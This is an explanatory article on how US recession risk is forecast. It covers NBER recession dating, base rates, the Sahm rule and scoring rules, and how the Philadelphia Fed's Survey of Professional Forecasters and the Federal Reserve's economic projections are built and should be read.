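# Forecasting US recession risk: the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve's projections and their track records

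## What counts as a recession, and what does it mean to forecast one well?

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The NBER is a private research organisation, but its Business Cycle Dating Committee keeps the standard chronology of US expansions and recessions, and the government publishes none of its own. Most public discussion of whether a recession is coming rests on a quarterly survey of private forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and on the projections of the Federal Reserve's own policymakers. The survey goes back to 1968, so there is a long record to check. But the popular meaning of "recession" differs from the NBER's, and the official dates arrive so late that some recessions are over before the committee confirms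 them.

### The NBER's definition and the two-quarter rule

The committee dates each recession by its peak, the last month of the expansion, and its trough, the last month of the recession. A peak in March and a trough in September therefore make a recession of six months, April through September. The committee looks at the direction of activity, regardless of its level. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives the example of the recession that ended in June 2009. Payroll employment did not pass its previous peak until May 2014, nearly five years into the expansion.

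The committee judges a decline by its depth, diffusion and duration. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* page, a decline must meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. The committee counted the fall in activity after February 2020 as a recession, even though it lasted only two months, because the drop was so large and reached so much of the economy.

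The committee mainly uses six monthly series: real personal income less transfers (inflation-adjusted income excluding government benefits), nonfarm payroll employment, employment measured by a survey of households, real consumer spending, real manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It has no formula for weighing them, but in recent decades it has relied most on income and payrolls.

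The press often uses a shorter rule, under which a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP, the economy's output after inflation. Most recessions satisfy both definitions, but some periods meet only one. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles GDP, reported in *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022) that GDP fell at annual rates of 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2022 and 0.6 percent in the second. That met the two-quarter rule, but the committee did not date a recession. Payroll employment grew through both quarters, and in August 2026 the latest peak in the chronology was still February 2020. The recession the NBER dated in 2001 did not contain two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

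The committee gives several reasons for rejecting the rule. Two small declines in GDP need not amount to a significant decline in activity, and quarterly figures cannot identify the month of a turning point. GDP is also only one measure of production. For quarterly dates, the committee gives equal weight to gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up incomes instead of spending and should in theory equal GDP. GDP can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to a general slump. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) put growth in the first quarter of 2025 at −0.2 percent, mainly because of a jump in imports, which BEA subtracts when it calculates GDP. Consumer spending, investment and exports all rose that quarter. "Negative quarter" is a safer term for a quarter in which real GDP falls, because it doesn't imply a recession.

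### How often recessions happen

Eight recessions began between late 1968 and 2020. The dates below are from the NBER, whose committee has made formal announcements only since its creation in 1978.

| Peak | Trough | Length in months | Announcement of the peak | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | November 1970 | 11 | none | – |
| November 1973 | March 1975 | 16 | none | – |
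| January 1980 | July 1980 | 6 | June 3, 1980 | 5 |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | 16 | January 6, 1982 | 6 |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | April 25, 1991 | 9 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 26, 2001 | 8 |
| December 2007 | June 2009 | 18 | December 1, 2008 | 12 |
| February 2020 | April 2020 | 2 | June 8, 2020 | 4 |

Eight recessions began in the roughly 58 years from late 1968 to late 2026, which is about 14 percent of years. This is the base rate, the estimate to start from before looking at current news. For 85 months of that period, or about seven years, the economy was already in recession and a new one could not begin. Counting only the remaining 51 or so years of expansion raises the rate to about 16 percent, which is a better starting point for a forecast made during an expansion.

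Neither figure is precise, because eight recessions is a small sample. If recessions arrived at random at a constant yearly rate, eight in 58 years would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 27 percent a year (a 95 percent interval). The estimate also depends on the period chosen. In the NBER's table, peaks are on average 75 months apart for 1945 to 2020, a rate of 16 percent a year, and 59 months apart over the whole chronology since 1854, a rate of about 20 percent a year.

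*Real Gross Domestic Product*, a table of BEA growth rates on the St. Louis Fed's data site, FRED, shows that real GDP fell in about 29 of the 232 quarters from the end of 1968 to the third quarter of 2026, or one in eight, though the exact count shifts as BEA revises its figures. That rate of 12 or 13 percent is for a single quarter, while the 14 percent rate for recessions is for a whole year. Recessions began in 8 of the 232 quarters, or 3.4 percent. A forecast of a 15 percent chance of a negative quarter is therefore close to the historical rate, but a 15 percent chance that a recession will begin in that quarter is more than four times the historical rate.

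### Official dates, revised data and the Sahm rule

The committee waits to announce a peak until it is confident that a recession has occurred. It has not changed a date since 1978, but its announcements come late. It announced the March 2001 peak on November 26, 2001, in what turned out to be the last month of the recession. It took a year to announce the December 2007 peak, and by then the 2008 financial crisis had become acute. It announced the February 2020 peak after four months, its shortest delay so far, but the recession had already ended in April. The average delay for the six announced peaks is a little over seven months. Troughs take longer, between 8 and 21 months.

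Until the committee rules, forecasters must rely on monthly and quarterly figures that are later revised. BEA publishes an "advance" estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then a second and a third estimate at monthly intervals as fuller data come in. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) puts the average revision to the growth rate, whether up or down, at 0.5 percentage point between the advance and second estimates and 0.6 between the advance and the third. In a larger revision, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised growth for that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent within a month. Every September, BEA also revises at least the previous five years of data, using sources such as tax returns and annual business surveys.

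One of these updates erased the two-quarter recession of 2022. In September 2024, BEA revised growth in the second quarter of 2022 from −0.6 to +0.3 percent, so the country no longer had the consecutive declines that fit the traditional definition (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). By January 2026, FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (A191RL1Q225SBEA)* showed −1.0 percent for the first quarter of 2022 and +0.6 percent for the second. Those figures were also provisional, since the September 2026 update reopened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*.

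Estimates of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2025 have a similar history. BEA's estimate was −0.2 percent in May 2025, and FRED still showed −0.6 percent in June 2026. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) puts it at +0.1 percent. A forecast of negative growth for that quarter would have counted as correct for more than a year, until the estimate turned positive.

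Economists deal with this by keeping real-time data, the figures available when a forecast was made. A fair test of a forecasting method uses these figures, because revised ones contain information that nobody had at the time. The tester must also choose which version of the outcome to count as the truth. This choice rarely affects whether growth is positive or negative. The 2024 update changed the direction of GDP in only one of the 20 quarters from 2019 to 2023, the second quarter of 2022.

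The unemployment rate gives a quicker reading than GDP or the committee, since it comes out monthly and revisions to it are small. The economist Claudia Sahm built a simple rule on it. As FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator (SAHMREALTIME)* defines the rule, a recession has begun when

(three-month average of the unemployment rate) − (lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.50 percentage point.

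Suppose the lowest three-month average unemployment rate of the past year was 3.5 percent and the last three monthly rates are 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 percent. The current average is 4.0 percent, which is 0.5 percentage points above the low, so the rule signals a recession. Averaging over three months keeps a single unusual reading from triggering the signal.

The Sahm rule identifies a recession in its early months and does not forecast one. It can also give a false signal. The gap crossed the rule's threshold in July 2024, reaching 0.53 according to FRED, but the NBER has not dated a recession from then. The gap neared the threshold again in November 2025, at 0.43, then fell every month to 0.07 in June 2026.

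### Point forecasts, probabilities and how to score them

A point forecast is a single number for a future value, such as unemployment of 4.3 percent at the end of next year. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 20 percent chance that a recession will begin within 12 months. A point forecast of positive growth can leave a substantial risk of contraction, although people often take it to mean that the forecaster sees no danger. For example, an economist might expect growth of 1.5 percent next quarter and have past errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Zero growth would then be three quarters of a standard deviation below her forecast, and the probability of negative growth would be about 23 percent. If the standard deviation were 1 point, that probability would be about 7 percent.

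The usual score for point forecasts is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. For example, four forecasts of the unemployment rate might be off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1 points, the last because a recession began. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 1.21, their average is 0.325, and the RMSE is 0.57 point. The first three forecasts alone would have had an RMSE of 0.17. Because squaring makes large errors count heavily, a single recession can determine how accurate a forecaster looks over many years, so two forecasters' RMSEs are comparable only if they cover the same period.

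For probabilities the equivalent is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives recession probabilities of 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent in four successive years, with a recession beginning in the fourth, has gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The squares average 0.055. Always answering 50 percent would earn 0.25, but that is an easy standard to beat. A better benchmark is someone who ignores the news and repeats the base rate. With eight recessions in 58 years, a constant forecast of 14 percent scores

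(8 × 0.86² + 50 × 0.14²) ÷ 58 ≈ 0.119.

A forecaster who put the chance at zero every year would get a worse score, 0.138, despite being right in 50 of the 58 years. Counting correct calls is therefore a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of a negative quarter on 50 occasions, about 10 of those quarters should turn out negative. If only 4 do, the forecaster overstated the risk. To be useful, forecasts must also give higher probabilities before recessions than at other times. The constant 14 percent forecast is almost perfectly calibrated over the 58 years, but it gives no warning because it is no higher before recessions. The Brier score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell these periods apart.

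A forecaster can turn a probability into a warning by setting a threshold and warning whenever the probability reaches it. A recession that begins without a warning is a miss, and a warning with no recession inside the forecast's horizon is a false alarm. In the four-year example, a forecaster who warns at 50 percent or more makes neither mistake. With the same probabilities, lowering the threshold to 15 percent produces a false alarm in the third year, and raising it to 70 percent produces a miss in the fourth. The best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. A household deciding whether to put aside some savings can tolerate more false alarms than a company deciding whether to close a factory.

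## How does the Philadelphia Fed survey arrive at its recession risk?

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), forecasters give separate probabilities that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The bank averages the answers for each quarter. The survey has no question about recession, so the result is the risk of a negative quarter, although the bank's data file is named RECESS. Turning that average into the risk of a recession takes further assumptions.

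### The panel and its timetable

The American Statistical Association and the NBER started the survey in the fourth quarter of 1968. It was the first to update forecasts for the US economy every quarter, according to *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019). The older Livingston survey, which the *Philadelphia Inquirer* then ran, came out only twice a year. Victor Zarnowitz, an economist at the University of Chicago, promoted the new survey and studied its accuracy. By early 1990 he had retired and the sponsors had lost interest, and the survey stopped. Dean Croushore, who had just used the survey in his research, restarted it at the Philadelphia Fed with his colleague Leonard Mills and gave it its present name. To fill in the missing survey for the second quarter of 1990, they asked forecasters for printed copies of their forecasts from that time.

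Between 32 and 37 forecasters answered each survey from late 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. All of them forecast the economy as part of their jobs. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) lists economists at Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, Moody's Analytics, the University of Michigan and the manufacturer Eaton among recent participants.

The bank publishes each forecaster's answers under a confidential number instead of a name. Croushore and Stark cite research which found that when surveys publish names, some forecasters are much more likely to give extreme forecasts for publicity. Anonymity removes that motive, but it also prevents outsiders from checking any particular firm's record.

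The bank sends out the questionnaire on the day BEA publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, about a month into the new quarter. Forecasters have about 10 days to reply, and most do so in the last few days. The "current quarter" is therefore almost half over when they assess its risk, and they have already seen some of its monthly data. The bank publishes the results about three days after the deadline.

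The forecasters have only BEA's advance estimate of the previous quarter's growth. In November 2026, BEA revised third-quarter growth up sharply, but about a week too late for that month's survey.

### Medians and averages

The survey's main growth and unemployment forecasts are medians, so half the panel gave a higher number and half a lower one. The table shows these forecasts for the third quarter of 2026, along with the panel's average estimate of the risk of a quarter with negative growth.

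| Quarter | Median real GDP growth (annual rate, percent) | Median unemployment rate (percent) | Average risk of a negative quarter (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026:Q3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| 2026:Q4 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 20.0 |
| 2027:Q1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| 2027:Q2 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 22.0 |
| 2027:Q3 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 20.8 |

The median growth forecast is above 2 percent throughout, yet from the second quarter in the table onward the average risk of a decline is about one in five. These figures are compatible because a forecast of 2.3 percent with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points implies a 20 percent chance of a quarter of negative growth. The median unemployment forecast rises by only 0.1 point, far less than the 0.5-point rise that triggers the Sahm rule.

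For each calendar year, each forecaster also divides 100 percent among 11 ranges of GDP growth and another 100 percent among 10 ranges of unemployment. The bank then averages the probabilities in each range. These averages show roughly how likely the panel thinks a bad year is. They are less useful for spotting negative quarters, because annual growth compares the average level of GDP in one year with the average in the year before. Suppose GDP is 100, 101, 102 and 103 in the four quarters of one year and 104, 103, 104 and 105 in the next. GDP falls in the second quarter of the second year, but growth for that year is still about 2.5 percent.

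One extreme answer can move the mean much more than the median. If five forecasters expect growth of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and −6.0 percent, the median is 2.1 percent and the mean is 0.5 percent. For a point forecast, the median is therefore a better guide to what a typical panel member expects.

Medians work badly for probabilities over several ranges because they may not add up to 100 percent. If three forecasters each put 60 percent on a different one of three ranges and 20 percent on each of the other two, the median for every range is 20 percent, and the medians add up to only 60 percent. The mean for every range is 33.3 percent, and the means add up to 100 percent.

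The risk of a negative quarter is a single number, so a median would be possible there too, but it could hide the fears of a minority. If 20 of 32 forecasters put the risk at 10 percent and the other 12 raise their estimate from 20 to 60 percent, the median stays at 10 percent while the mean rises from about 14 to 29 percent. A rise in the mean can occur because everyone is a little more worried or because a few people are much more worried. The individual answers show which, and the bank provides them on its main page for the survey, the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*.

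Averaging also cancels out some of the errors that individual forecasters make, but not those that most of the panel shares. Weitz (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, compared the panel's probability forecasts for GDP with those of company finance chiefs in a separate survey. The finance chiefs disagreed among themselves three times as much as the professionals did, yet the two groups' averages matched.

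### The anxious index

The anxious index is the average probability that forecasters give to a fall in real GDP in the quarter after the survey. It leaves out the current quarter, for which they already have some data. The name comes from a September 2002 article by David Leonhardt of the *New York Times*, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*. The index stood at 32 percent in February 2001, a month before the peak that the NBER later dated to March. By the second quarter of 2002, with the economy improving, it had fallen to 14 percent.

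The index was 24.0 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reported that the index fell to 20.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and rose to 25.1 percent in the second, when forecasters also lowered their growth forecasts for the following three quarters. In the third quarter, the index fell to 20.0 percent.

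The estimated risk for a given quarter often changes sharply once that quarter begins. In late 2025 the Philadelphia Fed panel put the risk of a decline in the third quarter of 2026 at 24.8 percent. The estimate was 25.1 percent in the second-quarter survey, then fell to 13.3 percent in the third-quarter survey. Forecasters know little that would set a quarter apart from others until it is under way and they can look at its jobs and spending figures.

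The newest survey came out in mid-November 2026. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, by the economist Menzie Chinn (2026), summed it up as "Continued growth, low probability of negative growth." By the end of that month, neither of the first two quarters in the table above looked likely to show negative growth. According to Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026), BEA's estimate for the third quarter was well above zero, and the Atlanta Fed's running estimate for the fourth was 2.9 percent.

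### From five quarterly risks to one

The third-quarter survey put the risk of a fall in GDP at 13.3, 20.0, 21.5, 22.0 and 20.8 percent for five successive quarters. These figures alone don't determine the chance that GDP will fall at some point in that period, because that also depends on how the quarterly risks are related, which forecasters give no information about.

If the quarters were independent, a decline in one would make a decline in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through all five without a negative quarter would then be

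0.867 × 0.800 × 0.785 × 0.780 × 0.792 ≈ 0.336,

which leaves a 66 percent chance of at least one.

The chance that GDP falls in at least one of the five quarters must be between 22 percent and about 98 percent. The lower figure is the risk for the second quarter of 2027 alone, and it would apply if GDP never fell in any of the other quarters without also falling in that one. The upper figure is the sum of the five risks, and it would apply if GDP never fell in more than one of the five quarters.

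The highest figure is unrealistic because negative quarters tend to come in groups. The eight recessions since 1968 lasted almost 11 months on average, so a forecaster who fears a recession will usually report a higher risk for several neighbouring quarters. Croushore and Stark give the example of someone who expects a recession later in the year and reports risks of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 percent for successive quarters. This grouping also makes 66 percent too high. But negative quarters don't always come in groups, since a jump in imports or another temporary disturbance can produce a single one during an expansion.

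A simplified example shows how much the grouping matters. Assume that each of the five quarters has a 20 percent risk of being negative, close to most of the survey's figures, and that the economy will either be in recession for the whole period or expand throughout. In a recession, each quarter has a 60 percent chance of being negative. In an expansion, the table uses the lower chance that keeps each quarter's overall risk at 20 percent. Within each scenario, the quarters are independent.

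| Chance of recession | Risk per quarter in an expansion | Chance of at least one negative quarter in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6% | 61% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 53% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 39% |

All three rows would produce the same answers on the survey form, even though the chance of recession is three times as high in the last row as in the first. Across the rows, the chance of at least one negative quarter falls as the chance of recession rises, because more of the risk comes from scenarios with several negative quarters. For the survey's actual figures, a roughly 40 to 60 percent chance of at least one negative quarter is more plausible than 22 or 66 percent. But the quarterly averages alone are not enough to determine how likely a recession is.

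Disagreement within the panel has a similar effect. Suppose two forecasters in ten put the risk at 60 percent for every quarter and the other eight put it at 10 percent. The average is 20 percent. Even if each forecaster treats the quarters as independent, their average chance of at least one negative quarter is 53 percent, the same as in the middle row. Applying the same calculation to the panel's quarterly averages would give 67 percent.

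Recessions are also rarer than quarters of falling real GDP, because the NBER's criteria for a recession go well beyond GDP. *Are We in a Recession*, a Philadelphia Fed report, still calls a fall in real GDP "undoubtedly the most characteristic symptom of a recession." At the historical rate of 3.4 percent a quarter, the chance that a recession will begin within any five quarters is about 16 percent. Reading the 66 percent figure as a recession probability would mean assuming a risk about four times as high.

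### Surveys that do ask about recession

SPF forecasters do not say whether they expect two negative quarters in a row, how far GDP might fall if it does fall, or when the NBER might date the next peak. Other surveys ask about timing directly. In February 2026 the National Association for Business Economics (NABE) asked its respondents when the next recession, as determined by the NBER, would start. Three percent thought it had already begun, 17 percent expected it to begin in 2026, 14 percent in the first half of 2027, and 45 percent in the second half of 2027 or later. Another 22 percent did not know or had no opinion.

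This question matches the NBER's definition better, but its results are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent saw a 30 percent chance of a recession starting in 2026 and a 70 percent chance of a later start, they could all choose the later date, and the published share for 2026 would be zero.

When the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School asked macroeconomists when they expected the next recession, the most common answer was 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The respondents thought a collapse in AI-related spending was the likely cause. Their growth forecasts were similar to those in the November SPF. Forecasters can't name a cause in the SPF's regular questions, so a reader can't tell from a 20 percent risk what worries the panel.

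### Comparing surveys from different years

Forecasters have estimated the risk of a fall in output since the first survey in 1968, so the anxious index has an unusually long record. But the measure of output has changed. Until 1992 the survey used gross national product (GNP), which counts what Americans' labour and capital produce anywhere in the world. It then switched to GDP, which counts production inside the United States. In 1996 it also adopted BEA's newer method of adjusting for inflation, which regularly updates the prices used to weight different goods. When growth is close to zero, such changes can determine whether a quarter counts as negative.

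Some of the other questions have a shorter history. Forecasters have forecast real output directly only since 1981, so for earlier surveys a researcher has to work out expected real growth from the forecasts for nominal GNP and prices. The probability ranges for unemployment date from 2009. The ranges for growth have also changed. In 2019 one range covered growth from 1.0 to 1.9 percent, but by 2026 the form had a boundary at 1.5 percent. A change in the probability of a given range can therefore reflect a change in the survey form.

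The panel changes too. Croushore and Mills invited many new forecasters in 1990 and tightened the deadline, so the surveys before and after that year differ in who answered and in how much recent data they could have seen. Smaller changes are frequent. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 37 participants, five more than the survey two quarters later. If a panel of 37 puts the average risk at 20 percent and five members who all answered 40 percent then drop out, the average falls to about 17 percent, even if none of the remaining 32 changed their estimate. Researchers can check for this by tracking forecasters' confidential ID numbers from one survey to the next, but the bank warns of important caveats about these numbers.

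## How are the Federal Reserve's median projections made, and what do they say about recession?

Four times a year, the Federal Reserve publishes the individual forecasts of the policymakers who set US interest rates in its Summary of Economic Projections (SEP). The forecasts cover growth, unemployment and inflation, and news reports mostly quote the medians. The policymakers don't publish a probability of recession, or even of a single quarter in which the economy shrinks. To learn about recession risk from the forecasts, readers have to combine them with the policymakers' answers to two multiple-choice questions and a table of past forecast errors.

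### What each policymaker submits

The Federal Reserve is the US central bank, and its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. Up to seven governors from the Board in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks attend the committee's meetings. All of them, up to 19 people, may submit projections, but only 12 vote at any one time.

Each participant first chooses an "appropriate" path for the federal funds rate, the overnight rate between banks that the Fed steers. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) defines this as the path the participant considers most likely to bring about maximum employment and stable prices, as they interpret those goals. The participant then gives the most likely outcome for the economy under that path.

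The growth projections are for the change in real GDP from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, and the unemployment projections are for the average rate in the fourth quarter. The inflation projections are for the rise in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) over the same period as growth, both with and without food and energy prices. In March and June the projections cover the current year and the following two, and in September and December they cover one more year. Participants also project the longer-run values at which they expect growth, unemployment and overall inflation to settle if no further shocks hit the economy.

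Policymakers submit the outcome they consider most likely, so many of their concerns about recession don't appear in the projections. Suppose a policymaker sees a 70 percent chance of continued expansion with unemployment at 4.2 percent, and a 30 percent chance of a recession that raises it to 6 percent. The probability-weighted average is about 4.7 percent, but the policymaker would submit 4.2 percent because it is the most likely outcome. With only these two possibilities, the projection would include a recession only if its probability exceeded 50 percent.

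The interest-rate assumption can have the same effect. A participant who thinks that current rates would cause a recession can assume rate cuts and project continued growth. That forecast describes what would happen if the committee took the participant's advice, which it may not. In June 2026, nine participants expected to need a higher rate by the end of the year, eight thought the current rate would be enough and one saw a need for a cut (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). Their unemployment forecasts therefore assumed different policies.

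Measuring growth from one fourth quarter to the next can also hide a short recession. GDP fell by only 1.0 percent over the four quarters of 2020, because most of the spring's collapse had reversed by the end of the year. GDP grew by 1.3 percent over the four quarters of 2022, although BEA initially reported declines in each of the first two quarters.

### From individual forecasts to medians

To find the median, Fed staff put the projections in order and take the middle one. With 19 projections this is the tenth, and with 18 it is the average of the ninth and tenth. The "range" runs from the lowest projection to the highest, and the "central tendency" is the range after dropping the three highest and three lowest projections.

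The projections for growth in 2025, which participants submitted that June, show how this works:

| Growth in 2025 (percent) | Number of participants |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 |
| 1.2–1.3 | 5 |
| 1.4–1.5 | 8 |
| 1.6–1.7 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 1 |

The median was the tenth projection, 1.4 percent. The central tendency, which excludes the three highest and three lowest projections, was 1.2 to 1.5 percent. The range was 1.1 to 2.1 percent.

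The staff repeat this for each variable and each year separately, so the medians need not add up to a forecast that anyone holds. Suppose there were only three participants:

| Participant's outlook | Growth (percent) | Unemployment (percent) | Inflation (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak demand | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| B: fast productivity growth | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| C: overheating | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
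| Median | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The median for growth comes from C, who expects an overheating economy, while the medians for unemployment and inflation come from B, who does not. None of the three expects this combination. The median for 2027 can also come from one person and the median for 2028 from another. Outsiders can't reassemble the individual forecasts, because the release doesn't show which numbers came from the same person. Saphir notes that policymakers concede readers can't see how a participant's views on jobs and inflation affect that person's interest-rate path.

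### The medians in 2026

The biggest change in the medians during 2026 was in inflation. A three-month war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and between March and June the median for PCE inflation in 2026 rose by almost one percentage point. Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* compares the March and June medians, and the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) gives the interest-rate medians for both months. The September and December figures are from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2026).

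| Median projection (percent) | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2026 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Growth, 2027 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Growth, 2028 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Unemployment, end of 2026 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Unemployment, end of 2027 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Unemployment, end of 2028 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| PCE inflation, 2026 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
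| PCE inflation, 2027 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| PCE inflation, 2028 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Federal funds rate, end of 2026 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Nothing in the table suggests a recession. The committee raised its target range for the federal funds rate by a quarter point at the September meeting, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) put the unemployment rate at about 4.1 percent at the time. The September medians therefore implied no change in unemployment over the following two years, even with higher interest rates. Private forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's third-quarter survey expected slightly higher unemployment, 4.3 percent in 2027.

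The September medians are also hard to interpret as a single forecast. Median growth was above its longer-run median of 2.0 percent in every year, which would normally push unemployment down, but median unemployment stayed flat. A temporary rise in productivity could explain both, but the growth and unemployment medians may also have come from people with different outlooks.

At the December 8–9 meeting, the median projection for growth in 2026 rose to 2.9 percent. The median for the federal funds rate at the end of 2027 rose from 4.1 to 4.6 percent, but the median for unemployment at that date rose by only 0.1 percentage point. Even the most pessimistic individual projections were fairly mild. Among the 18 participants who submitted projections, the lowest forecast for growth in 2027 was 1.5 percent, down from 2.0 percent in September, and the highest for unemployment at the end of that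 year was 4.6 percent, up from 4.5 percent.

### What participants say about risk

Participants can express worries that their point forecasts leave out by judging the uncertainty and risks around their projection for each variable. They say whether the uncertainty is higher than, lower than or broadly similar to its level over the past 20 years, and whether the risks are weighted to the upside, weighted to the downside or broadly balanced.

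In June 2025, 13 of the 19 participants said the risks to growth were weighted to the downside, four said they were balanced and two said they were weighted to the upside. For unemployment, 14 said the risks were weighted toward a higher rate, and none said they were weighted toward a lower one. The Fed calculates an index from these answers by subtracting the number of downside answers from the number of upside answers and dividing by the total. For growth, the index was (2 − 13) ÷ 19, or −0.58.

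This index measures how many participants lean one way, but not how far they lean. If all 19 thought a recession slightly more likely than a boom, it would be −1. If five thought a recession almost certain and the rest saw balanced risks, it would be only −0.26. The growth index was −0.76 in October 2007, two months before the peak, which the NBER later dated to December. Its lowest level through June 2025 was −0.95, in March 2025, and no recession followed.

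In March 2020, when the pandemic recession had just begun, participants submitted no projections at all.

### The table of past errors

The Fed also publishes the typical size of past forecast errors. The June 2025 edition gives root mean squared errors (RMSEs) for forecasts of the years 2005 to 2024:

| Typical error (percentage points) | Current year | Next year | Year after next |
|---|---|---|---|
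| Real GDP growth | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | ±0.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | ±1.0 | ±1.7 | ±1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | ±0.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.3 |

These are average errors for a group of private and government forecasters that includes the Fed's own policymakers and staff, so they don't measure the accuracy of the medians alone. They cover only summer forecasts, to match the June release. If future errors resemble past ones and the risks are balanced, about 70 percent of outcomes should fall within one root mean squared error (RMSE) of the projection. The Fed draws this band around its medians in a "fan chart".

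These errors are much larger than the disagreements among participants. In June 2025, forecasts for unemployment at the end of 2026 ranged from 4.3 to 4.7 percent, while the 70 percent band ran from 3.1 to 5.9 percent. A narrow range of projections therefore shows that policymakers agree, but the outlook may still be risky.

### Turning the unemployment median into a probability

With the error table, a reader can estimate the chance of a rise in unemployment. The December 2026 median for the end of 2027 is 4.2 percent, and the typical error for the following year is 1.4 points. An outcome at least half a point above the median would be 4.7 percent or more. On a normal curve centred on the median, that is

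(4.7 − 4.2) ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.357 standard deviations above the centre,

and the chance of a result at least that high is about 36 percent. The true error for a December forecast is probably smaller than 1.4 points, because the forecasters have about six more months of data than in June. An error of 1.2 points would lower the chance to 34 percent. Either way, the past errors imply about a one-in-three chance of an unemployment rate higher than any of the 18 participants projected.

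This figure is not the probability of a recession, because unemployment can rise without one. Average unemployment rose from 3.6 percent in the fourth quarter of 2022 to 4.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024, and the NBER dated no recession in between. With a median growth projection of 2.5 percent for 2027 and an error of 1.8 points, the same method gives a much lower chance, about 8 percent, that GDP will be lower at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. But a recession could begin and end within that year and still leave GDP higher than at the start.

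The normal curve is also the wrong shape for unemployment. Because it is symmetric, it gives the same 36 percent chance that the rate will end at least half a point below the median as above it. In the June 2025 fan chart, the lower end of the 70 percent band for late 2027 was 2.5 percent, which implies about a 15 percent chance of a lower rate. Monthly US unemployment has not been below 2.5 percent since the series began in 1948.

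Unemployment usually drifts down slowly in expansions and jumps in recessions, so forecasters make many small errors and a few very large ones in the same direction. Suppose that in nine years out of ten their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 point, and that in the tenth year a recession leaves unemployment 4 points above the projection. The RMSE over all years is then

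√(0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 4²) ≈ 1.35 points,

close to the published 1.4. But the probabilities differ greatly from those of a normal curve with the same RMSE:

| Unemployment compared with the projection | Normal curve | Nine ordinary years and one recession |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 point lower | 36% | 14% |
| Within 0.5 point | 29% | 61% |
| At least 0.5 point higher | 36% | 24% |
| At least 3 points higher | 1% | 10% |

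In this example, the normal curve overstates the chance of a modest rise and greatly understates the chance of a severe one. The last row matters most for recession risk, and there the normal curve is wrong by a factor of more than seven.

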